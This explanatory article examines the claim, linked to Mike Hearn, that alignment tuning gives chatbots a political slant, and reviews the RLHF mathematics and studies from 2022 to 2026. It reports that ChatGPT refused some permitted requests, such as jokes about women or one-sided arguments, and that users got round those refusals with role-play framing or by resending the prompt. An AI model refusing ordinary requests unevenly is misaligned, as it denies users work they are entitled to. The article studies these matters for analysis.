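# Mike Hearn's critique of political bias from the alignment tuning of chatbots

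## Who Mike Hearn is and how a chatbot is tuned

Mike Hearn is a software developer who worked on the digital currency Bitcoin for about five years and writes a blog on programming, politics and economics. The critique linked with his name is that alignment tuning gives chatbots a political slant, meaning a consistent tilt towards one political side in their assertions, refusals, emphasis and omissions. Alignment tuning is the later training that makes a language model follow instructions and keep to its developer's rules of conduct.

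Hearn was a senior software engineer at Google for almost eight years, working first on maps and satellite imagery, then on Gmail, spam and account security. In an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *On Native Bitcoin Apps, Open Source Communities* (2015), he recalled that in April 2009 he found the paper that introduced Bitcoin and emailed its pseudonymous author, Satoshi Nakamoto, with basic questions. He later wrote his own version of the software, bitcoinj, because the original would not run on phones; Bitcoin Wiki's *Mike Hearn* lists him as bitcoinj's original author. He left Google in 2014 to work on Bitcoin full time. He worked at R3, a firm that builds blockchain software for businesses, from 2015 until 2021, when he moved to an advisory role to run his own company, as CoinDesk reported in *Former Bitcoin Developer Mike Hearn Steps Down From Enterprise Blockchain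 Firm R3*.

Hearn left Bitcoin publicly in January 2016, when he published *The resolution of the Bitcoin experiment*, an essay declaring that the project had failed and that he had sold all his coins. The dispute was over a one-megabyte cap on each block, the batch in which the network records payments. Hearn and other developers had released Bitcoin XT, a modified version of the software that let the operators who produce blocks vote to raise the cap, and the administrator of the main discussion forums responded by deleting posts that mentioned it. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Prominent Bitcoin Developer Declares the Digital Currency a Failure*, judged that his complaints were essentially about the community's internal politics. Hearn described the dispute as a conflict between rule by a "consensus of experts" and "ordinary people picking whatever policies make sense to them". The essay came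 out almost seven years before ChatGPT. His public career has been in software engineering rather than language model research, so his reputation is weak evidence for or against the critique, and how developers train chatbots matters more.

### Pretraining and example answers

A chatbot starts as a base model, a language model that has been pretrained but not yet tuned for conversation or safety. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The first choice that could reflect political values is therefore which texts to include. Developers choose the sources and languages, and they may filter the collected text. One method removes every document that makes a model likely to produce trigger phrases researchers wrote in advance. If the phrases are meant to catch abuse, the filter can also remove writing that only discusses abuse,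 or the ordinary speech of some group.

A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that became the template for chatbot tuning, shows the difference. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, then the company's base model, why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced more questions, with mock-mystical answers about the flavour of smelly feet. InstructGPT, the tuned version, produced a paragraph in the tone of a helpful assistant, though it accepted the silly premise.

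Developers also tune chatbots for accuracy, not just manners. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a developer wants a model to contain knowledge of a misconception that half the population believes, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Somebody has to select among the answers a base model can produce. That selection is easy to defend on a question of fact and much harder to defend on a contested political question, though the training procedure is the same for both.

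The selection begins with example answers written by raters, people paid to write or compare model answers under the developer's instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The choice of raters may also be political, and Ouyang and colleagues are unusually open about how they made it. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers as sensitive if they could stir strong negative feelings, which included political text. They then measured how often each candidate's labels matched their own, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Candidates also had to rank answers much as the researchers did and write careful replies to sensitive prompts.

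This test measured alertness more than opinion, so a conservative and a socialist could both pass it, but admission still depended on the researchers' own sense of what is sensitive. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. These figures do not show how the raters vote, and American party labels would fit many of them badly.

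### Comparisons, the reward model and reinforcement learning

Judging answers is quicker than writing good ones, so in the second stage the raters ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs of answers. These rankings are the human feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of alignment tuning in which people's choices between answers guide the model's training.

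The answers raters reward depend on their instructions. OpenAI asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. During training it told raters to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations it put truth and harmlessness first. In one political example from the evaluation instructions, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the answer should refute the premise, which is plainly false. The same instructions listed avoiding "biased language against a particular group" as harmless behaviour, but two conscientious raters with different politics could disagree about whether an answer contains such language.

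The paper also describes an instruction to raters that may have affected how a model answers. InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their own guidance, which told raters to reward epistemic humility. The raters would then have favoured answers that hedged, and the later stages of training would have reinforced the habit. The example is not political, and the researchers did not test their suspicion. But if a general instruction about tone can overshoot like this, an instruction about fairness or harm presumably can too.

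There was little political material to learn from. Raters marked 7.7% of the prompts used for the comparisons as asking for opinionated content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. This is some reason to doubt that politics dominated the training, but not a strong one, because the effects of tuning spread beyond the examples. Over 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT still followed instructions in other languages.

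Forty people cannot score every answer a model produces in training, so developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives each answer a numerical score. OpenAI tested how well these scores carried over to new people by splitting its raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop means that the reward models learned more than individual raters' tastes, but the test does not show how well the scores would fit people whom OpenAI would never have hired. Raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to limit costs, OpenAI had a single rater judge most comparisons.

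In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point, which for InstructGPT was the version already trained on the example answers. Without the penalty, the model would drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The choice of prompts also matters. OpenAI's came mostly from customers it had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had aligned the model to a specific group of people, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to human values in general.

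Developers have since varied this method. In one variant, a model compares the answers in place of human raters, using written principles or a rubric. This moves the political choice from the hiring of raters to the wording of the principles, and the judging model's own training becomes a new influence. Another variant, direct preference optimization, keeps the human comparisons but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes it as using exactly the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Skipping the reward model does not remove any slant in those comparisons.

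### How a majority grows

Two standard formulas describe what this procedure aims at. Both were still in use in late 2026, when *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) set out the same framework. The first, the Bradley-Terry model, links the reward scores to the raters' choices. If r is the score of an answer, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

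P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The odds in favour of A are exp(rA − rB), so they depend only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give A a chance of one half.

The second formula describes the ideal result of the reinforcement learning. Training maximises the average reward minus b times the distance from the starting model, where b is a number that the developer picks. A large b holds the model close to where it began, and a small one lets the reward dominate. The best trade-off between the two gives each answer the probability

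P(answer, tuned) ∝ P(answer, starting model) × exp(r / b)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the expression for A by the one for B, and using the first formula to replace the scores with the raters' odds, leaves a compact rule: the tuned odds equal the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/b.

Suppose that raters split 60 to 40 in favour of A, that the starting model gives A and B equally often, and that b is 0.1. The raters' odds are 1.5 to 1, so the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. The tuned odds are then 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so A appears about 98% of the time even though four in ten raters preferred B. The table gives the share of A for other values of b and for a nearly even split.

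| b | Share of A if raters split 60 to 40 | Share of A if raters split 51 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 88% |

This is an idealised illustration, not Hearn's argument or a measurement of any chatbot. The arithmetic is the same for either political side, so if raters leaned 60 to 40 to the right, the right-leaning answer would appear 98% of the time. The illustration shows that a tuned model can be extreme and very lopsided even when its rater pool is not.

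Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse this effect and call its extreme form preference collapse. They prove that the distortion remains even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly, so better data about the raters would not remove it. They also tried a different penalty that favours varied answers. On two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, it cut the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. This is decent evidence that the standard method contributes to the problem, but it reveals little about the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a related result, that a small b can push a model towards repeating a few valid answers in tasks where an answer is simply valid or not.

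Real training differs from the ideal in several ways. Developers can stop it before it reaches the optimum, which reduces the effect without removing it. Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI has done this. A real model also chooses among countless wordings, many of which mix A and B, and a balanced answer may well score higher than either. Raters also respond mostly to qualities such as clarity and accuracy. A 60 to 40 split is political only if politics swayed the raters in the same direction across many prompts.

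The starting model matters too. If it gives A only 10% of the time, the same raters and the same b bring A to about 87%. If it gives A 1% of the time, A reaches only about 37%, so it remains a minority answer even though the tuning favoured it. A chatbot can therefore lean the opposite way from its raters, and its answers alone cannot show whether a slant came from the tuning or from the pretraining texts. Separating the two requires comparing the base model with its tuned version.

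## Hearn's argument, his examples and the replies to him

A search found no writing by Hearn on the politics of chatbots and no replies to him. This section therefore describes the general argument, using other people's complaints as examples, mostly about ChatGPT in the months after its release in November 2022. Hearn may not agree with their examples or conclusions.

An argument of this kind can contain four claims, and critics often slide from one to the next:

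- Chatbots have a political slant.
- Alignment tuning, rather than pretraining, causes the slant.
- The views of staff and raters explain why the tuning leans the way it does.
- The companies intend the result.

The early complaints consisted largely of examples of slanted answers. Even a glaring one is evidence only that a slant exists, not of its cause, which a few critics tried to find.

### Jokes, fossil fuels and quizzes

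One of the best-known complaints was about jokes. *Woke ChatGPT's 'built-in ideological bias' could do more harm than good*, a press article from January 2023, reported that users found ChatGPT would tell a joke about men but called jokes about women "derogatory or demeaning". It also declined to joke about overweight people. The comparison between men and women is a broadly fair test because only the group changes between the two prompts, but it came from social media posts, with no count of how often each prompt failed. The refusal to joke about overweight people is also hard to explain as simple partisan bias. It looks more like a rule protecting groups that someone judged vulnerable. Such a rule may appeal more to the left, but it is not the same as favouring left-wing politicians or policies.

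Another complaint, from December 2022, was that ChatGPT would not argue that fossil fuels are better than renewable energy. Other users soon got it to do so by asking for a villain's speech in a story or one side of a college debate, or by telling it to write as a Republican. When one user asked plainly why fossil fuels are better, it gave a paragraph of advantages followed by a paragraph of drawbacks. Users also found that resending a refused prompt unchanged could produce an answer. A chatbot draws each answer at random from many possible ones, so a screenshot shows only one of them. Even with these workarounds, ChatGPT would be slanted if it argued for renewables on request but for fossil fuels only when asked to write as a villain. Testing for this would require running both requests many times and comparing the refusal rates.

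Defenders of ChatGPT replied that an accurate answer is not biased, and that nobody calls a chatbot partisan for linking smoking to cancer. They are right about questions of fact, including whether burning fossil fuels warms the climate. Their reply is less convincing here, because the user had asked for one side's best case rather than a verdict, and it does not apply to the jokes.

David Rozado, a data scientist in New Zealand, tested ChatGPT more systematically with a series of political quizzes. It scored as "liberal," "progressive" or "Democratic" on more than a dozen of them, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*. Similar results across different quizzes are unlikely to be a fluke, but they may not reflect ordinary use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised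 a related doubt in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, their criticism of a different study, which had reported that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats the vast majority of the time. When they put that study's 62 questions to ChatGPT, the version running on GPT-4 often refused to give an opinion. They thought the study was badly flawed but the question was worth pursuing. A quiz can't show whether a model that declines to choose between the parties still writes slanted essays.

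### Training text, filters or tuning

The critics disagreed about where the slant came from. Kurt Mahlburg wrote in an early 2023 article, carried by both The Daily Declaration and The Spectator Australia, that the technology itself was not biased and that its output depended on the data people had put into it. Rozado's first guess was similar. UnHerd (2022), a British opinion site, quoted him as saying that the most likely explanation was a large body of internet text in which "establishment sources of information" were overrepresented. This explanation attributes the slant to pretraining. If pretraining were the only cause, the critique of alignment tuning would fail even though the slant was real.

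Training text alone seems sufficient to explain some cases of bias. Far more writers have openly defended communism than fascism, so a model trained only to imitate human writing might well treat communism more gently, before any rater had seen its answers.

The UnHerd article accepted that the training text might explain some of the slant, but put more weight on OpenAI's explicit policies. It claimed that these stopped the chatbot from stating politically inconvenient facts, even ones that scientists agreed on, and took an example from the writer Richard Hanania. It was referring to content filters, which are usually separate programs that check a prompt or an answer and can block it, while alignment tuning changes the model that writes the answer. The two can look identical to the user. The difference matters to the argument because a company can loosen a filter quickly without retraining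 anything, and because a refusal caused by a filter is no evidence about the views of the raters who tuned the model.

One of OpenAI's own papers provided better evidence. It describes PALMS, the Process for Adapting Language Models to Society, which further trains a base model on a small set of texts that express chosen norms. OpenAI's researchers reported that they could shift the model's behaviour "in a specified direction with surprisingly few samples". Human evaluators then scored how well its output matched "our predetermined set of values". The writer Brian Chau drew attention to the method, and a forum post, *OpenAI's bias 'correction' explained*, relayed the passages he had quoted. *Why it's easy to Brainwash ChatGPT (OpenAI series, Part 2)*, part of a series that accused OpenAI of biasing its models through filters and "values-based training", said the papers behind this charge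 had a "smoking gun" nature.

That claim is too strong. The passages are good evidence that OpenAI could change a model's values with little effort and had chosen some values in advance, but they do not show that it used PALMS on ChatGPT or that the values were partisan. The researchers said they chose topics for their direct effect on human wellbeing, which leaves plenty of room for political judgement but is not an admission of it.

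Rozado trained a model to give conservative answers and called it RightWingGPT. His experiment and OpenAI's PALMS experiment both show that further training can produce a slant, and his shows that the slant can be to the right. Neither shows how much of ChatGPT's slant came from its tuning.

Asking the chatbot whether it is biased does not help either. When a writer for UnHerd pressed ChatGPT on its leanings, it answered that a language model has no personal beliefs and so cannot accurately be called biased, but that AI systems can reflect the prejudices in their training data. Critics and defenders could each quote part of this answer in support of their view. But the model learned to produce such answers in training, and it has no record of that training to consult.

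### Staff, raters and intent

Critics who think tuning causes the slant go on to blame the people who did the tuning, and they have some support from people with no political complaint. The blog post *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory* (2023) questions whether tuning a model to be helpful, truthful and harmless is as objective a task as it sounds. It compares the task with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for estimating what a group believes when no answer key exists. On that view, raters' scores measure what a particular group agrees on, and a different group could give different scores without anyone making a mistake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview that the bias he worried about most was that of the human feedback raters, and that selecting them was a part of the process the company understood poorly.

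This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show which way the raters leaned. It also fails to distinguish the raters from the people who wrote their guidelines, which the critique needs to do. A conservative rater who follows a progressive guideline will produce progressive data. If the guideline causes the bias, hiring more varied raters would change little.

Testimony from inside a company is more relevant to this claim than screenshots. *Former Googlers Weren't Shocked by Gemini* (Mind Matters, 2024) reports that some former employees told The Free Press they were not surprised when Google's image generator produced Black Nazi soldiers in early 2024, and that they attributed the results to the company's culture. They knew the company first hand, but former staff who talk to a critical outlet are not a random sample, and blaming culture does not explain how the images were produced.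 Somebody had to write an instruction, choose some data or approve a test result, and the accusation is much stronger when it identifies which of these happened.

Fear of embarrassment could also explain the slant. By late 2022 journalists routinely tried to make each new chatbot say something racist, and when they succeeded the company withdrew the product or promised to fix it. A firm staffed entirely by conservatives would have had the same reason to train its chatbot to avoid jokes about women. If fear of headlines is the cause, the slant should be concentrated on subjects that make headlines, such as race and sex, whereas a slant caused by the staff's own views should also appear on subjects like rent control or farm subsidies, where reporters are not looking for a scandal. The early complaints were mostly about subjects that make headlines, but either explanation would predict this,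 since users also chose to test those subjects.

The charge that companies intend the slant is the hardest to support, partly because it is ambiguous. OpenAI intended ChatGPT to refuse some requests, but it could have intended every one of those refusals without wanting, or even noticing, their combined political effect. Reinforcement learning can also turn a narrow majority among raters into a strong slant in the model without anyone choosing that outcome. OpenAI's public position, stated in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), is that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction", but a company that intended a slant would have every reason to say the same. Internal records could provide better evidence, such as a guideline that treats mirror-image requests differently or signs that managers had seen measurements of a slant and decided to keep it.

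## Tests of whether tuning causes political slant, 2022 to 2026

Researchers outside the companies cannot read such records, but they can ask a base model and its tuned version the same political questions. A slant that appears only in the tuned version must have entered, or become visible, during alignment tuning. The quizzes that people gave ChatGPT starting in December 2022 did not include this comparison.

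Comparing base models with tuned ones is difficult because base models often fail to answer the question. A neutral result from a base model can therefore mean that the model has no slant or that its answers are too incoherent to reveal one.

### Polls, partisan text and quizzes, 2023 and 2024

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American public opinion, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to each answer letter rather than waiting for a written answer. This method gives usable results even from a base model.

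They then scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched those of 60 groups of Americans. The score treats the answers as points on a scale. With four choices running from "a great deal" to "not at all", numbered 1 to 4, the distance between two spreads is the smallest average number of steps that turns one into the other, and

match = 1 − distance / 3

If everyone in a group picks 1 and the model puts all its probability on 2, the distance is one step and the match is 0.67. If the model puts everything on 4, the match is zero. Averaging over all the questions gave these results for some of the models:

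| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 j1-grande (base) | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| OpenAI davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.768 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.761 |
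| OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 |

The base models matched moderates best, while OpenAI's two newest tuned models matched liberals best. AI21's tuned model still matched moderates best, though its match with the very conservative also worsened and its match with liberals improved very slightly. Text-davinci-003 matched every group worse than davinci did, but the drop was smallest on the left. Its score fell by 0.053 with liberals and by 0.111 with the very conservative. One reason for the overall drop is that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, and no real group of voters is that uniform. Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a modest majority in this way.

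OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, well-educated and well-paid groups, which roughly fits what OpenAI had published about its raters. Santurkar and colleagues declined to conclude that the raters were the cause, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated its commercial models. All nine models are long obsolete, and the companies described them in too little detail to be sure that every "base" model was untuned.

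Another way to look for the cause is to change the pretraining text and leave out the tuning. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news sites or Reddit. They measured the effect with the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 propositions that scores people from −10 to 10 on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

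Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller, and news text moved RoBERTa by an average of only 0.64 points on that axis. The experiment shows that pretraining text can cause a slant without any raters. But nobody pretrains a chatbot on purely partisan text, so the sizes of these shifts are a poor guide to those in a commercial model.

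Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political quizzes to 24 chatbots, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. On the Political Compass, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one, which is left-wing and libertarian. Most of the other quizzes agreed, but the Nolan Test rated most of the chatbots as centrist, and Rozado did not explain the discrepancy.

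Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored near the centre, but answers picked at random scored almost the same, so the result isn't strong support for the critique of tuning. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were not valid answers, against 11% of the chatbots'. The program Rozado used to sort responses into the quizzes' permitted answers agreed with his own reading 93% of the time for the chatbots but only 56% of the time for the base models. He called this part of the study inconclusive. Pretraining might create a slant that appears only after tuning has taught the model to answer coherently, even if the tuning itself is neutral.

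Rozado then extended his earlier RightWingGPT experiment to both sides, training one copy of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 passages of left-leaning text and another on about 32,000 passages of right-leaning text. Each copy moved to the intended side. Ordinary tuning does not concentrate on one side's political writing, though, and Rozado warned against taking his results as evidence that companies slant their models on purpose. He suggested that other developers' models may have picked up ChatGPT's leanings by training on its answers, but doubted that this could explain the results for all 24 models.

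### Whether forced answers predict free ones

Rozado's prompts, like those in most such studies, pressed the model to choose one of the permitted answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this pressure changes the result by giving the Political Compass test to ten tuned models without telling them to choose. Four gave no valid answer to any proposition, and even the most compliant model failed to pick a side about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63% argued both sides.

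Small changes in wording also affected the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's chart for 2020.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small French model, to take a clear stance in free text such as a blog post. GPT-3.5's majority answer flipped on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral's on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. About two thirds of the flips that affected the economic score moved it to the right. A forced-choice quiz may therefore make a model seem more left-wing on economic questions than its writing is, although some of the change could come from the models disagreeing more in prose.

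Rozado replied that the quiz results were consistent. His chatbots leaned left across repeated attempts, different developers and nearly all the quizzes, and their scores typically varied by only about 7% between attempts. He accepted the objection to forced choices. The results of Röttger and colleagues partly support him, since both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart under every rewording of the multiple-choice prompt tested. The quizzes seem to show which way a chatbot leans more reliably than how far, but they remain close to useless for base models.

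### Slant from training on facts

If tuning does create a slant, the raters' politics are an obvious possible cause. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) removed that influence by training reward models on true and false statements instead of raters' preferences. They used four datasets: questions designed to draw out falsehoods, claims checked against Wikipedia, science questions, and about 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They trained reward models of three sizes on each dataset, making twelve combinations.

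To measure slant, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, also leaned left.

Before training, the researchers removed the political material they found in the facts, which would have been the obvious explanation for the slant. It made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others. They also considered style. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could confuse the two. A very simple model that sees only short runs of words reproduced the slant on the machine-written facts, so style may explain that case. The simple model did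 not reproduce the slant on the other three collections.

Critics could still reply that the data is slanted in ways a search for political topics would miss. Somebody chose which popular errors to correct, Wikipedia's editors have their own views, and GPT-4 and Gemini also leaned left in Rozado's quizzes. This reply has some merit, but eleven of the twelve combinations fit the pattern, so a flaw in any single collection cannot explain it. A stronger objection is that GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and if it made the left-wing ones more plausible or better phrased, the reward models may have been responding to that.

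Left-leaning statements on climate change could have scored higher because more of them are true. That is a poor explanation for labour unions, the topic on which the fact-trained models leaned furthest left, because that dispute is largely about values. On taxation and the death penalty, the same models scored right-leaning statements higher. Fulay and colleagues did not identify the cause of the slant, but their result means that a left-leaning reward model is weak evidence of left-leaning raters.

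### Ordinary answers and newer chatbots, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to judge chatbots' answers instead of using quizzes. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements by 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

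Because Republicans and Democrats agreed, the finding is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. But it measures perception, and people can perceive an accurate answer as slanted when the facts favour one side. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant considerably, especially among Republicans, which suggests that much of it is a default that a developer can change without retraining the model. The study did not try to separate the effects of tuning from those of pretraining.

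*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) added three measures that work on free text, and its results differed from those Rozado had reported a year earlier. The first measure counted two-word phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants". For the other two, GPT-4o mini classified the models' policy recommendations as left, centre or right, and rated how warmly the models wrote about 290 public figures. On all three measures, the base models also leaned left, but more mildly than the chatbots. The base models again came out near the centre only on the quizzes.

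The phrase count is the most convincing of these because it does not use another chatbot as a judge. When Rozado applied it to 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of the outlets' bias. The base models' incoherent writing may have hidden part of their slant, but taken at face value, the results for the models mean that tuning strengthened an existing slant.

Rankings of individual chatbots are much less dependable. Rozado ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash among the most slanted, but the Americans in Westwood's study judged Google's Gemini models the most neutral. The studies used different measures and may not have tested the same versions. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies.

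Somewhat newer chatbots also lean left on political quizzes. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), all eight models tested, among them Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scored as economically left and socially libertarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used a version of the Political Compass that places a model near the centre if it responds only to the format of the options. Larger tuned models still leaned left and libertarian, but the paper cautions that this does not prove a stable ideology in every model. Neither study separates the effects of tuning from those of pretraining. But if companies in California and China produce chatbots with similar scores, the politics of one company's staff cannot be the whole explanation. Shared web text could be a cause, and so could developers copying one another's answers, as Rozado has suggested.

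### Following the slant through training

A few developers publish their training data and the intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can study them more closely. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied one such model, OLMo 3, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They had other language models classify samples of the training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in OLMo's main pretraining text, 6.3 to 1 in the example answers used for tuning, and 4.5 to 1 in the preference comparisons. About 2.5% of the tuning data was political, compared with an average of 5.4% across the pretraining collections they studied.

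The researchers then gave each version of the model 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers per statement to average out the effects of wording and chance. OLMo's base model already took the same side as its tuned versions in all eight policy areas. For instance, it favoured a larger welfare state and opposed restrictive migration policy. Its stances were weaker than those of the tuned versions, and two were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

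This is the most direct evidence so far against the claim that tuning alone creates the slant, though it comes from a single small model. The tuning data was much more lopsided than the pretraining text, however, which gives the critique some support. The paper also reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the stances in OLMo's data and those of the model, but these are weaker evidence. They are based on eight policy areas, and every collection of data leaned the same way in each area, so the correlations cannot show which text shaped the model. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, a 2025 study of models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between those leanings and the tuning data.

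Other comparisons suggest that the effect of tuning varies by question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) got base models to answer by including worked examples in the prompt. Tuning Llama 3.1 and OLMo had a small or moderate effect on the answers to most of its seven questions, but in several cases it reversed their direction, including for both Llama models on stay-at-home parenting. An average over many questions can hide such reversals.

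*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) also measured bias in OLMo 3 at several stages of its training. The share of tests showing bias rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferences, and 51.5% after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These figures support the idea that tuning adds bias, but they cover bias overall, so they don't show how much of it is political.

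The strongest case for tuning as a source of slant concerns countries rather than parties. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their tuned versions, using invented disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down a neighbour's military aircraft. They asked the models which side had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They based their main results on the scenarios where the models' answers usually switched sides between the two questions, as they should. They also swapped the order of the countries to cancel out any habit of choosing the first option.

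Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 is the clearest example. Its base model, pretrained mostly on Chinese text, was close to neutral on China, but the tuned version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, tuning moved the model in the direction one would expect from its maker's nationality. On a simple count, that result is not statistically significant, and only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The Qwen result still shows that a marked preference can appear during tuning even when the base model gives readable, near-neutral answers. Bladon and Bent could not tell which step of tuning produced the preference, or whether anyone had intended it.

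### What raters add

A preference that appears during tuning may come from the pretrained model rather than the raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two pretrained models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. When the researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. Reward models that simply copied the raters should not have differed in this way, and the same difference was present in the original pretrained models.

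More preference data narrowed the gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in the researchers' own experiments. Two reward models that another team trained with a different method still differed after more than 630,000. Christian and colleagues examined values such as freedom and love, not left-right slant. If political values behave similarly, some of the slant that researchers attribute to tuning when they compare base and tuned models began in pretraining and passed through the reward model.

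Direct evidence on raters' politics remains scarce. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions could shift many of their choices in the same direction, and proposes an audit to detect such shifts, but it does not measure raters' political views. A decisive experiment would have left-wing and right-wing raters judge the same answers under the same guidelines, then tune a separate copy of one base model on each group's choices. Repeating it with different guidelines would show whether the raters or their instructions matter more.

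## How companies and governments have handled political slant, 2023 to 2026

Only the developers could run that experiment on a commercial chatbot, because they hold the raters' records, the full guidelines and the comparisons. OpenAI disclosed a little of this material in February 2023, less than three months after it released ChatGPT.

### What developers disclose

In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI accepted that many complaints about biased or offensive answers were valid. It explained that its guidelines for raters covered only a few categories of request, and that the model generalised from the raters' choices to everything else. Staff met the raters every week to answer questions and clarify the guidance. OpenAI also published its guidelines on political and controversial topics, which told raters not to favour any political group, and said it regarded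 any bias that emerged anyway as a bug.

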